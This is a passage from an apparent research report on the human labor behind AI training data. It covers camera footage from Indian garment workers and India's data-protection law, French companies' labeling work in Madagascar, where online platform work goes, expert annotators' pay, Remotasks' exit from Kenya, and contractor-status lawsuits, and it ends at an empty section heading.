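India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 protects data about a person who can be identified from the data or in relation to it. People can be identified fairly easily from a face or a voice, but usually not from their hands at a sewing machine. Astha Kapoor, who runs a research institute in Bengaluru, told Scroll that such footage therefore falls outside the Act. She would give workers collective rights over it because, if robots learn to sew, the harm would fall on tailors as a group rather than on the person whose hands appear in the video.

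Pasi (2026) argues in *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap* that whether the Act covers footage can change as the footage is processed. The collectors at Pearl Global wrote down camera numbers beside worker IDs, which made the raw footage traceable to a person, so the Act would probably cover it. Once a company has removed those links and mixed the footage with other people's, the Act may no longer apply, and it has no explicit test for when it stops applying.

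Pasi's argument seems stronger in this case, at least at the start of the chain. The cameras also recorded conversations, and Build AI's public datasets still group clips by factory and worker number. Anyone with a list matching those numbers to names could identify the worker in each clip.

The question is mostly theoretical for now, because most of the Act's privacy provisions, including those on consent, do not take effect until mid-2027. The parts in force mainly define terms and set up a regulator, the Data Protection Board. So even if Egolab complied with the Act, as it claimed, this gave workers little protection.

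Even then, Section 7(i) will let employers process personal data without consent "for the purposes of employment" or to protect themselves from loss. Pasi thinks this exception could plausibly cover the productivity reports, but not the sale of the footage to another company. If Pasi is right, a collector would need the workers' consent for the sale, even if the factory could monitor them without it.

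Labor law adds limited protection. It regulates wages and hours, and the factories were already paying for the hours they filmed. An employer can tell a tailor what to sew, but it is much less clear whether it can also tell her to produce footage for someone else. Many workers would also struggle to show what they had agreed to, because fewer than one in five Indian factory employees have a written contract, according to The India Forum. Rosario's constitutional argument might offer more protection, since he holds that nobody can waive a fundamental right by agreeing to bad terms.

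India's IT ministry has started to examine one company in the industry, Pronto, a home-cleaning service whose workers wore cameras in customers' homes. Pronto says customers could choose whether to allow recording. Pasi points out that Pronto's safeguards are mostly about the customer and hardly mention the cleaner wearing the camera.

### Collection in other countries

Objectways also pays Americans to film their housework, because most clients for that kind of footage are in the United States and want it shot in American homes. For example, an employee told NPR that a robot that has learned to grip the steel plates many Indians use might crush the ceramic ones common in American kitchens. NPR does not say what the Americans are paid, so it is unclear how much more they earn than Sriramyachandra.

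Reka, an AI company, has released more than 10,000 hours of household footage from paid collectors worldwide who film their own routines. Lightwheel's *EgoSuite-Open100K* comes with a statement that everyone recorded gave informed consent, including to the release of the footage. These are the companies' own assurances, and Egolab made similar ones. Still, they show that a company releasing a large dataset can at least tell users how it handled consent.

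*IndEgo* (Chavan, Imgrund and colleagues, 2025), a project led from a research institute in Berlin, presents about 197 hours of first-person footage of industrial tasks such as assembly and woodworking. Egocentric-100K is about 500 times larger, so an academic project like this is a poor guide to what companies would do in European factories.

Singapore is a more useful comparison, because it is rich and has a large, highly automated manufacturing sector. eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem* (2026) reported that the practice had not yet emerged there as of July. A fuller comparison would also need to include the terms on which robot makers collect footage in China, which has a large robotics industry and many factory workers.

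### India on the four tests

India does fairly well on *level*. Several collectors operate there, and the documented cases of employers imposing cameras without explanation are Indian. But reporters looked for such cases in India after the viral video, so similar practices elsewhere may have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear where the largest public datasets come from. *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a blog post from the data-labeling company Labellerr, places the workers in Egocentric-100K in Southeast Asia, which does not include India.

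There is hardly any evidence on whether data collection moves toward less protected people. Cameras were still in use in Karur six months after the public outcry, and no collector is known to have moved to another country because of differences in the law. A better test will come in mid-2027, when India's consent rules take effect. Pearl Global also has factories in Bangladesh, Vietnam and Indonesia. If collectors stop filming in India and start in countries like these, that would support the claim that collection moves toward the less protected, particularly if wages have barely changed.

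Whether data collection *selects* less protected people depends on how the company does it. Most of the Pearl Global workers Scroll met were migrants from villages in Bihar or West Bengal, and were Muslim, Dalit (from the castes once treated as "untouchable") or from other disadvantaged castes. These less protected workers got the cameras without an explanation. The collectors may simply have chosen a garment factory and filmed whoever worked there. By contrast, Objectways employs people in its studio to film themselves, such as Rani N., an engineering graduate who folds towels on camera about 90 times a day.

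Low wages do less to explain why this collection happens in India than they do for labeling. A collector that films people at their regular jobs doesn't pay their wages, so low wages don't directly save it money. They matter mainly because they help keep hand-sewing in India, where textiles directly employ about 45 million people. A robot developer that wants footage of sewing would have good reason to go there whatever the privacy law. But neither low wages nor the need for real factory footage required anyone to hide the purpose from Kirubakaran. Her employer could tell her to wear the camera, and no rule yet in force required the collector to get her consent.

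## Madagascar and the evidence for price, language and skill

A robot developer who wants footage of sewing has to go where people sew, but people can label a photograph of a lunch tray almost anywhere. French AI companies send much of this labeling work to Madagascar, a poor island country off southeast Africa. They could have sent it to many other countries, so their choice shows more clearly how much wages, language and skill matter.

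The fullest account is *Where does AI come from?*, the three-continent study that found Venezuelans in the lowest-paid segments of platform work. Paola Tubaro and four other researchers began the study in France in 2018. They expected speech and text work to go where people spoke the language it required, and soon learned that many French technology companies were looking for workers in poor, mostly French-speaking countries. Between 2020 and 2022 they extended the fieldwork to Madagascar, Spain and Latin America, with a few interviews in Cairo for comparison.

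| Place | Questionnaires from workers | Interviews | How most people worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 908 | 92 | From home, on a platform open only to French residents |
| Madagascar | 294 | 215, including 180 workers | In the offices of small and medium-sized companies |
| Spain and Latin America | 2,428 | 58 | From home, on two international platforms |
| Egypt | None | Managers of three companies | In company offices |

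These are large numbers for a study of this kind, but they don't allow a simple comparison of countries. The researchers recruited most of their Malagasy respondents through companies and their Latin American ones through platforms, so a difference between the two groups may come from the recruitment method. They also say case studies are poorly suited to causal tests. Their evidence is better for understanding why companies organized the work as they did.

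### What Madagascar offered French companies

Low pay was an obvious attraction. The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*, an article by the Madagascar researchers, draws on interviews with 30 founders and employees at 22 AI companies in Paris. Most of the data work for these companies' products went to Malagasy contractors, whose workers mostly earned €96 to €126 a month. For a 160-hour month, that is 60 to 79 cents an hour. France's minimum wage in early 2023 was about €1,700 a month before deductions, at least 13 times as much.

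That gap explains why the work left France, but many countries have wages as low as Madagascar's. Language narrows the choice, because even when the work is labeling photographs, the instructions and the conversations about difficult cases are in French. About 26% of Madagascar's people speak French, compared with 3% of Egypt's, and several of the small Egyptian companies in the study worked for clients in China and the Gulf.

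Madagascar also had an industry ready to take the work. In 1989 it created tax-free zones for textile companies, and French businesses soon began using them for digital publishing. Call centers followed. By 2018 the country was exporting $73 million of computing services a year, the second-highest figure in French-speaking Africa. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes data work there as a continuation of the call-center business, with much the same offshoring arrangements. Of the 48 digital-service companies in the tax-free zones, French people owned 26 and Malagasy people owned nine.

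Several of these advantages come from Madagascar's colonial history, which brought the French language to the country and helped create the business ties that French companies now use. The Conversation uses the researcher Jan Padios's term "colonial recall" for this pattern, in which former colonies supply business services to the countries that once ruled them.

Three quarters of the workers who answered the questionnaire had at least some higher education, 87% were under 34, and 68% were men. Low pay discouraged people with families to support, because Antananarivo, the capital, was becoming more expensive.

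It is less clear whether weak protection was also a reason. Malagasy employment law protects workers much less than French law does, unions are weak, and many workers did not know their rights. The Conversation describes these conditions as making the workers' position more precarious, but not as a reason French companies gave for coming. A company would be unlikely to volunteer such a reason in an interview.

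### Employment contracts in return for discretion

Measured by employment contracts, the work moved toward better-protected people. The Malagasy office workers in the study generally had a contract, while the French platform workers had none. The Malagasy workers also had computers and an internet connection from their employers, colleagues to ask for help, and pay that varied less from month to month.

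In practice, the French workers were probably still more secure. Just over two thirds had another job, so they could more easily ignore a bad task. French labor law did little for them on the platform, because they counted as independent businesses.

French companies used employers in Madagascar partly because they did not want strangers handling their data. On an open platform, a client can reach thousands of people quickly but has little control over who sees its material. That lack of control matters more when workers check an unreleased product than when they record their voices, since a client collecting recordings mainly wants volume and variety. The Malagasy companies' work included updating maps for military use, which required access to sensitive data. *Where does AI come from?* describes an exchange in which workers got more secure contracts and the client got discretion.

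*The problem with annotation. Human labour and outsourcing between France and Madagascar* (2023) traces two French start-ups' AI products to the workers who annotated their data, using interviews with 26 data workers and eight start-up employees. One product is a canteen checkout that recognizes the food on a customer's tray. The start-up that makes it considered Amazon's labor platform but rejected it because the labels were poor. Its chief executive preferred an outsourcing firm, where he could "keep a hand on almost-employees".

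The canteen work shows why experience was useful. Menus change, so the annotators had to keep learning new dishes. When customers started putting their phones on their trays, the annotators had to mark the phones so that the company could blur them. Team leaders in Madagascar answered most questions and passed the rest to the start-up over a chat channel. A platform that hired different people each week would have had to explain all this repeatedly.

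Annotation made up only 1 to 5% of the cost of such a project. If the share is 5% and the work would cost ten times as much in France, doing it there would raise the cost of the whole project by 45%. Moving it to another low-wage country that was a fifth cheaper than Madagascar would save only 1%, and the start-up would have to train a new team. A labor rule that made Malagasy labeling 20% more expensive would likewise add only 1% to the project's cost, giving this buyer little reason to leave. The same rule would affect a company whose main product is labeled data much more.

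The contracts still left workers exposed. Their employers worked from crowded suburban offices, had little money and depended on a few foreign clients. The employers often paid late, and wages rose more slowly than prices. *Where does AI come from?* describes many of the contracts as short-term, but according to The Conversation, people in formal companies were generally permanent staff. Supervisors earned eight to ten times as much as ordinary workers, but few workers could move into these jobs, partly because French clients and expatriates filled many management positions.

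Below these companies was an informal tier, in which someone with a good reputation on an international platform would win tasks and share them among relatives and friends, sometimes in a living room or a cybercafe. The relatives and friends had neither an employment contract nor their own platform account. Tubaro argues that workers' families and local employers cover part of the cost of data work because the pay does not.

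### The people behind the shop cameras

The second product was a security system for shops. The start-up, which the researchers call AIView to hide its identity, connected its software to a shop's existing cameras. The software was supposed to recognize a shoplifter's movements and send an alert to the staff's phones.

In fact, people on the outskirts of Antananarivo were watching the shoppers. They received clips of six to eight seconds, almost live, and had less than a minute to decide whether a clip showed a theft. They worked in shifts that covered nights and weekends. One annotator said that if a child broke a bottle, the annotator would label the clip "suspicious" and the shop's employees would get an alert. The researchers suspected that the software did little more than find human figures in the clips. They use the term "AI impersonation" for people doing work that a client believes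 software is doing.

The annotators also labeled stored clips, which could help train software to replace them. Having people watch may therefore have been a stage in developing the product as well as a deception. Le Ludec (2025) studied AIView and a system for public spaces in *Who makes the images legible?* and found that automatic surveillance always relied on people to label the data and interpret what the system reported.

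Price is a good explanation for sending this job abroad. Watching one camera day and night takes about four people on 40-hour weeks, and paying four French guards would defeat the purpose of automating the job. Speaking French was less important. AIView used three annotation companies in Madagascar but also one in Indonesia, so a buyer with mostly visual work could look beyond the former French colonies.

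As with Meta's smart glasses, strict privacy law did not keep the recordings in the countries where they were made. The shoppers were in France and other rich countries, and most had little reason to suspect that someone in Madagascar was looking at them. Distance may also have helped keep the human labor out of sight, though the researchers do not show that the company chose Madagascar for this reason. In Egypt, the owner of a data company told the researchers that workers in a Cairo suburb checked feeds from Chinese face recognition cameras. The researchers could not establish whether anyone believed that software was doing that job.

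French law has not stopped the wider market either. The Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025) describes a journalist's investigation of Veesion, a French company that sells theft-detection software, and the Malagasy annotators who had worked on it. According to the journalist, France's highest administrative court found the technology illegal in June 2024, yet hundreds of businesses went on using it. *French supermarkets are turning to AI to catch shoplifters* (Farrant, 2026) reports that thousands of French supermarkets were using AI to detect shoplifting by February 2026. The findings about AIView do not show whether those systems rely on live human watchers.

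### When local jobs disappear

Case studies can show how a company made its choice, but larger datasets are better for separating causes. One of the clearest results comes from a study of the United States, *Unemployment and Online Labor* (Laitenberger, Viete and colleagues, 2018), which used internal records from Microworkers.com, a platform for small tasks such as transcription and matching pictures. The study divided the country into 657 commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work, and followed each for 20 quarters from 2011 to 2015.

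The researchers compared each area with itself as its unemployment rate changed, because a comparison between rich and poor areas would also reflect differences in education and internet access. They removed changes that affected the whole country. To deal with other local changes, they also predicted unemployment from each area's mix of industries. If car manufacturing declined nationally, for example, they would expect more job losses in an area with many car plants, whatever else was happening there.

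When unemployment rose by one percentage point, 11.4% more people registered on the platform and 9.6% more new users completed a task. The number of active existing users did not rise significantly. People did more of the work during normal office hours, which suggests that it was replacing lost jobs, but most did not stay on the platform long.

This supports part of the explanation for Venezuela, where people turned to platforms as local wages collapsed. It also shows that hardship can increase the supply of workers without any change in the law. But the study measured only people looking for work, so it doesn't show where companies choose to hire. A platform could get more American sign-ups in a recession and still send most of its tasks to Asia.

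The American effect was strongest in places with few college graduates, whereas the workers in Madagascar, Egypt and Venezuela were often highly educated. Graduates in a rich country usually have better options than tasks that pay a few cents, but they may not where professional salaries are very low. Who turns to these tasks in a crisis can therefore depend on what other work they can get.

### Where online jobs go

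The poorest countries don't get most of the online work, as they should if companies simply chased the lowest prices. *The polarisation of remote work* (Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 1.8 million jobs on one large freelancing platform between 2013 and 2020, and compared 139 countries. Workers in India, Pakistan, the Philippines, the United States and Bangladesh did more than half of the jobs. In 2020, only 15% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa hosted at least ten jobs per million people, while almost every country in Europe and North America did. Kenya was an exception, with 34 jobs per million people, close to the United States' 37.

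In their statistical model, countries with lower prices had more projects, as did those with better education, better internet access, a stronger IT sector and English as a language. Within poorer countries, however, richer regions got more of the work, especially the capital. The researchers concluded that work does not go to the places with the lowest prices, because those places tend to lack connections and skills.

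The model accounted for 72% of the variation in project numbers between countries. This figure overstates the evidence for price and skill because the model also included population, and large countries have more projects partly because they have more people. The price level alone explained only a minor share of the variation.

The poorest people are often offline, so platforms can't hire them. This is a problem for the simplest version of the claim that data collection moves toward the least protected people. The claim could still hold among people with a laptop and a degree, which would fit Venezuela better than the rural poor.

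Buyers also differ in where they hire. The Braesemann and Marpe (2023) *Study on Online Labour Platforms in the context of Human Rights*, written for GIZ to inform the use of Germany's supply-chain law, examined 1.85 million projects, of which 36,800 came from German clients. Workers in India, Bangladesh and the Philippines did the most work for these clients. But German clients hired a larger share of their workers in Europe than the market as a whole did, especially in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

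Much of that preference probably comes from language, because the projects that went to German-speaking countries were often writing jobs. Shared working hours and familiarity may have helped too. Neither this preference nor the German clients' projects in Bangladesh shows that they chose workers by how well protected they were. The study uses data collected by the Oxford team behind the 139-country analysis, so it is not an independent check on that team's results.

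The bigger limitation of both is that they cover freelancing in general. Software development and design make up much of the market, and Americans on the platform charged more than $30 an hour. A designer with a portfolio can bargain in a way that someone outlining pedestrians in images cannot, so small tasks may follow prices more closely than freelance work does.

The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* examines a platform for small tasks. This work is closer to data work, although marketing jobs such as driving traffic to websites are also common on the platform. The share of its workers from low- and middle-income countries rose from half in 2009 to 84% in 2023. South Asia contributed most of the increase, while sub-Saharan Africa remained underrepresented. This is the kind of movement critics describe, but internet access was also spreading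 quickly in poorer countries during those years, so the increase may partly reflect more people there being able to join.

### Earning more than the minimum wage

The World Bank note also concludes that workers in poorer countries could earn more than their national minimum wage. Its researchers calculated this from average earnings per task in each country, rather than by measuring anyone's monthly income. They worked out how many tasks a person would have to finish in an hour to reach the minimum. More than 90% of tasks took about ten minutes or less, so the target looked achievable in many countries.

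Hourly earnings depend heavily on how long each task takes and whether another is always available. The average task paid a little under 15 cents. At that rate, someone working without gaps earns just under 90 cents an hour if each task takes ten minutes, and nearly $4.50 if each takes two.

Reported incomes in Egypt support the World Bank when compared by the hour. Raymond and colleagues found that platform workers there earned an average of $1.22 an hour, above the minimum wage of about $147 a month, or 92 cents an hour for 160 hours. But the workers spent an average of only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, so their average platform income was $58.76 a month, 40% of the minimum wage.

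The workers' rate of $1.22 an hour was above the minimum, but they would have needed about 28 hours of work a week for their total pay to reach the minimum wage. Some did not want that much work, since nearly half had another job. Others complained that tasks arrived unpredictably, and the higher rate was little help to those who couldn't get enough hours.

It also doesn't give a contractor any right to the same rate next month. The World Bank's finding is better evidence that the work can be attractive at local prices, which helps explain why people sign up without being forced or deceived.

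Some organizations deliberately recruit vulnerable people and pay them above the minimum wage. Humans in the Loop hires refugees and other people affected by conflict to label data, at rates above the local minimum. Karya offers data tasks to poor people in rural India through a phone app and pays the equivalent of 20 times the minimum wage, according to the World Bank. Critics of the industry say companies select people with few alternatives. These two organizations do the same, but they pass on much more of the benefit to workers. So recruiting vulnerable people does not in itself show that a company wants to exploit them.

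### Adding protection to the comparison

Braesemann and colleagues describe no predictor that measures labor or privacy protection. The World Bank uses minimum wages to judge pay, but not to explain where the work goes. This gap matters because countries with low prices often also enforce rights poorly. If buyers preferred weak enforcement, part of that preference could appear as an effect of price in a model that includes prices but not protection.

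A better study would follow many countries over several years and estimate something like this:

log(hours of data work) = a × labor protection + b × consent protection + c × wages + d × graduates + country effect + year effect

The country effect accounts for whatever stays the same in a country, such as its language and colonial history. The year effect accounts for changes that affect every country, such as a boom in demand for chatbots. If *a* is negative, data work tends to grow in a country when its labor protection weakens and to shrink when protection improves. Consent protection needs its own term because a rule on iris scans may not affect work such as outlining pedestrians in images.

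The protection scores would have to measure what people can enforce, including whether the rules cover contractors and how long a court takes to decide a case. Because better protection can raise wages, researchers should run the analysis both with and without wages. If the effect of protection largely disappears when they include wages, buyers may be reacting to the higher pay that protection brings rather than to the rules themselves.

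French companies would be a good place to start, since they could buy similar work in Madagascar, Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire or Cameroon, where many people speak French. If one of these countries began enforcing its labor law and French contracts then moved to the others, while relative wages and internet service stayed about the same, language and price could not easily explain the move. If the contracts stayed, that would count against the claim, at least for buyers like the canteen start-up. Researchers would need to separate confidential projects from simple ones, since a trained team is harder to replace.

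Researchers would also need to rule out political trouble as the reason for a move. Madagascar had riots in the autumn of 2025. En-Contact's *In Madagascar, call centre activity partly spared by protesters* (2025) reported that the rioters had left the largest call centers alone, but a cautious client might still have looked for a second supplier. A fall in Madagascar's share after that date would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of its labor law. One move rarely settles the question, so the study would need contract records from many buyers, showing the type of task, the hours and the country where people actually did the work.

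## Expert annotation in rich countries

A start-up can send photographs of lunch trays to workers in Antananarivo, but it will probably hire an American lawyer to judge an argument about American civil rights law. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to teach and grade AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These lawyers hardly seem to be among the least protected people, and the growth of work like theirs looks like the strongest evidence against the claim that data collection moves toward such people.

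### Why better models need specialists

Chatbots learn partly from preference feedback, in which a person reads two answers and picks the better one. When chatbots made obvious mistakes, almost any careful reader could do this. But when a chatbot writes fluently about drug interactions, a reader without medical training may not be able to tell a correct answer from a dangerous one.

Code is easier to check than a legal brief or a treatment plan, because a computer can test it by running it. For work that can't be tested this way, AI companies pay professionals to write a test, usually a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer must contain. For example, for a question about a feverish child, a pediatrician might give four points for the right dose, three for asking about other medicines and three for explaining when to go to a hospital. Another AI model can then score thousands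 of answers against the rubric, and the developer trains its model to score higher.

For a feature in *The Verge*, Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of people who do this work. Some write rubrics, some write ideal answers, and others look for questions that the model gets wrong. Teams of bankers or consultants spend days role-playing a fictional company, and their emails and forecasts become the setting for testing a model.

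Demand for any one kind of expert can be brief. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, buys a batch of data from chemists, and pauses the project to see whether the model has improved. It may then want only organic chemists, or no chemists at all. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 the model could answer nearly everything he asked, and he was lucky to submit one.

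*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models. Developers could instead ask their own models to do the grading.

### Pay and headcount

Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as companies that recruit professionals for annotation work and present themselves as a kind of Uber for AI training. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported in November that platforms such as Mercor were offering $100 an hour or more. Less specialized work pays less. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, AFP) found that Outlier, a Scale platform, listed $30 to $50 an hour in late 2025 for experts in biology,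 Malay or coding in Spanish. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its suppliers to pay labelers at least $16 an hour.

The companies' headcounts measure different things. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* reported that Mercor was placing tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor put the number of people working each week at about 30,000. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports the company's claim that its network has more than five million experts. If both numbers are right, about one member in 170 works in a given week. Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum recording artists, which is weak evidence about its typical worker.

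A platform can keep a large pool of idle experts at very little cost, because it owes independent contractors nothing while they wait and software can conduct their first interview. The experts go unpaid while they wait, and many cannot easily do without the income. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a brutal job market, alongside people with full-time jobs who do the work on the side. Several of Dzieza's interviewees had lost their previous work to AI. On the test of *selection*, they partly resemble the Venezuelan engineering students who labeled street scenes. Both groups got the work because of their education and accepted its terms because they had lost other options, though American professionals' pay would have to fall much further to reach Venezuelan wages.

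None of these headcounts shows where the experts live.

### Where NVIDIA's annotators lived

Wang and colleagues published the locations of the people who produced their preference feedback. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of chatbot answers, with three to five people judging each pair. Scale recruited the annotators for the general, STEM and coding parts of the data, and Translated, a translation company, recruited those for the multilingual part.

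| Part | Special requirement | Largest shares of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | United States 57.3%, Britain 16.9%, Canada 10.8%, Australia 3.3% |
| STEM | Relevant degree | United States 58.9%, Britain 17.0%, Canada 10.2%, Australia and Mexico 3.1% each |
| Coding | Experience in software engineering | United States 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4%, Canada 6.8% |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0%, United States 5.6% |

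Scarce skills do not seem to explain why this work stayed in rich countries. The United States, Britain and Canada supplied 86% of the STEM annotators and 85% of the general ones, even though the general part required no degree. Coding required professional experience, but those three countries supplied only 36% of its annotators, about the same share as India and Egypt together.

So expertise alone does not keep work in rich countries. A programmer in Cairo can check a Python function as well as one in Chicago. But someone in Cairo may find it harder to judge whether a chatbot's advice would sound natural to an American, which could explain why even the general part stayed in a few English-speaking countries. Price probably helped spread the coding work, since Scale considers regional living costs when it sets pay.

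The coding part is a weak counterexample on the test of *level*. Egypt has about 1.4% of the world's people but supplied 15% of the programmers. The Palestinian territories, with less than 0.1%, supplied 4.7%, and annotation began around August 2024, during the war in Gaza. But Canada was as overrepresented as Egypt, so a company could have produced much of this pattern by looking for programmers who know English, without considering anyone's rights.

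Most of the multilingual annotators lived where people speak the languages in question, including in some poorer countries. Benin, where French is the official language, supplied 2.1% of the annotators, compared with 5.0% from France.

This is one dataset, from one buyer and two suppliers, and it covers preference feedback on mostly English text. A dataset of labeled street scenes could look completely different. The percentages are shares of people, not hours, so a quarter of the programmers could have done half the work. The dataset does not include hourly pay, and because it covers only one period, it cannot show whether work was moving toward or away from any country. Some of the locations may be wrong, because people in low-wage countries buy or rent accounts registered in rich ones, as AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes.

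Kenya and Nigeria have many English-speaking graduates, but the two countries appear only in Translated's part, with 0.6% each. Pakistan does not appear at all. Scale had closed its older platform, Remotasks, in all three countries about five months before the annotation began.

### Remotasks leaves Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan

Kenyan workers on Remotasks had trouble getting their money before they lost their accounts. In *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Okinyi (2024) recounts that the payment company AirTM told them in December 2023 it was investigating their earnings. AirTM later froze accounts, claimed that workers had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. Okinyi, who had worked on the platform, recorded testimony from other workers, including a father who could not pay his sick child's medical bills.

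Remotasks then ended its Kenyan operations on March 8, 2024. An email to workers, quoted in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024), gave no specific reason but promised to pay them for completed work. Scale also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month and stopped new sign-ups in India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland. The journalist Gold, summarizing a Rest of World investigation, wrote that a spokesperson attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols" and the poor communication to an administrative error.

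In October 2025, Scale gave Rojas a different explanation, saying it had reduced its presence in Kenya but had closed labelers' accounts because the labelers broke its internal rules. Both explanations could be true if Scale had found so much fraud that it gave up checking people one by one. But leaving a country also closes the accounts of people who followed every rule.

The dispute over wages depends on what Scale counts as acceptable work. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, told CBS News that Remotasks would close an account the day before payday and cite a policy violation. Scale replied that it had paid for any work done "in line with our community guidelines". Both statements could be true, since Scale could withhold pay for a finished task by citing a violation. But Scale later told Rojas that workers had received payment for all completed tasks, which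 contradicts the workers' accounts.

According to CBS News, Remotasks closed in Kenya as workers were starting to complain publicly. This resembles Meta's departure from Nairobi, but it is weaker evidence that work moves toward less protected people. No court had given Remotasks workers new rights, and complaints in Kenya do not explain why Scale left Nigeria and Pakistan at the same time. Wages were low in all three countries, so they do not explain the departures either. Security concerns fit the simultaneous closures better, though Scale has not published evidence of a breach or widespread fraud. It is also unknown who took over the tasks. They may have gone to better-protected people or to nobody.

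### Americans on $15 an hour

Many American data workers earn far less than the lawyers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

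Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% waited more than eight. Only 30% said they received pay when no tasks were available. A person with the median wage and median hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn about $11.75 per hour at the computer.

A union survey is likely to attract workers who are unhappy with their jobs, so these percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The study also concludes that AI companies are driving a race to the bottom in rich and poor countries alike, but one survey in one country cannot show that conditions are getting worse. Fifteen dollars an hour is far more than Kenyans earned for their work on ChatGPT, so the comparison between the two countries is more convincing for insecurity than for pay.

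Americans who had an employer faced that insecurity too. GlobalLogic, a contractor that helps train Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay differences and asked for better conditions. The timing does not prove retaliation. Google told Rojas that GlobalLogic was responsible for employment conditions, much as Meta maintains that it never employed Sama's moderators.

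In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which around 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited them to do the same job under a new name for $16, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. According to Dzieza, a supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire from states where the minimum wage was higher than the project's rate, although people already on the project could stay.

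A company was therefore steering recruitment within a rich country away from states with a stronger labor rule. In some ways this is better evidence than Meta's move to Accra, because the supervisor stated the reason and the states share a language. But it is only one message about one project. The rule also sets a wage, so this case doesn't show whether the company was avoiding the protection or the pay.

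### Contractor status in court

Mercor could keep paying $16 in California only by treating its workers as independent contractors, who have no right to the minimum wage. California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it does not control how she works, that her work falls outside its usual business, and that she has an independent trade.

Mercor may struggle to prove that its workers are independent contractors. Software tracked one of Dzieza's interviewees to the second, and providing such work to AI labs is Mercor's main business. A practicing lawyer who grades answers in the evening clearly has a trade of her own, but this is less clear for someone whose only income comes from writing rubrics.

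Dzieza counted three class actions that workers had brought against Mercor in six months over their status as contractors. Others had sued Surge and Scale on similar grounds, and Scale was settling. Workers suing Scale also allege that it failed to pay wages and exposed them to disturbing material, such as tasks that required them to ask a chatbot how to poison someone. Scale declined to discuss the cases, but told Rojas that it warns people about sensitive topics and lets them stop at any time.

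Well-paid experts can also lack consent protection. To join Mercor, people may have to speak to an AI interviewer on camera, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. In *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, Bindley (2026) reported that Mercor faced at least seven class actions within weeks of a data breach at another company.

The speed of those lawsuits is a sign that American contractors are much better protected in practice. The Kenyans who lost their Remotasks accounts in March 2024 were still considering legal action 19 months later. But working in a rich country does not guarantee payment. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker in Britain who says he received nothing, and Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about wage theft.

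### Weak countries or weak employment status?

Venezuelan labelers, French platform workers and American rubric writers all worked without employment contracts, although their countries have very different labor laws. This suggests that data work moves toward people with weak employment status more than toward countries with weak labor laws. That would be unsurprising, because a platform that hires only contractors can recruit in France or California and still avoid most of the obligations that make employing people there expensive.

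The claim is much less convincing for office work. French start-ups chose Malagasy employers over open platforms because they wanted discretion and a team that knew the job. Meta moved its moderation from one employer to another. In the Indian textile factories, employment made collection easier because a supervisor could tell a tailor to wear a camera. Companies accept employing workers, and sometimes prefer it, when they need control over the workers or the data.

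Wages, language and skill do more than contractor status to explain which countries get the work. Platforms can hire contractors almost anywhere, so contractor status does not explain why NVIDIA's programmers were in Egypt. Employment status affects how much a country's laws can protect the workers there.

The California lawsuits may provide a better test. If a court ruled that Mercor's workers were employees, the company would have to pay Californians at least the minimum wage or hire elsewhere. Glenn Danas, a lawyer at one of the firms suing Mercor, told Dzieza that if data workers organize, companies can recruit somewhere cheaper, whereas Uber needs its drivers to be in a particular city. That threat is credible for people who tag Instagram videos, but much less so for attorneys hired for their knowledge of American law. If the tagging left California after such a ruling while the legal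 work stayed, that would be evidence that companies move work to avoid employment obligations when they can easily replace the workers.

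## What working conditions do to human feedback

A company that moves simple labeling to cheaper workers saves money only if the labels are still good enough to use. It can check the outline a worker drew around a pedestrian against the image. Preference feedback, in which workers choose between two chatbot answers, is harder to check because often neither answer is simply correct. If hurried or anxious workers give worse feedback, AI companies have a selfish reason to treat them better. The strength of that reason depends on the kind of mistakes the workers make.

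### How a choice becomes a score

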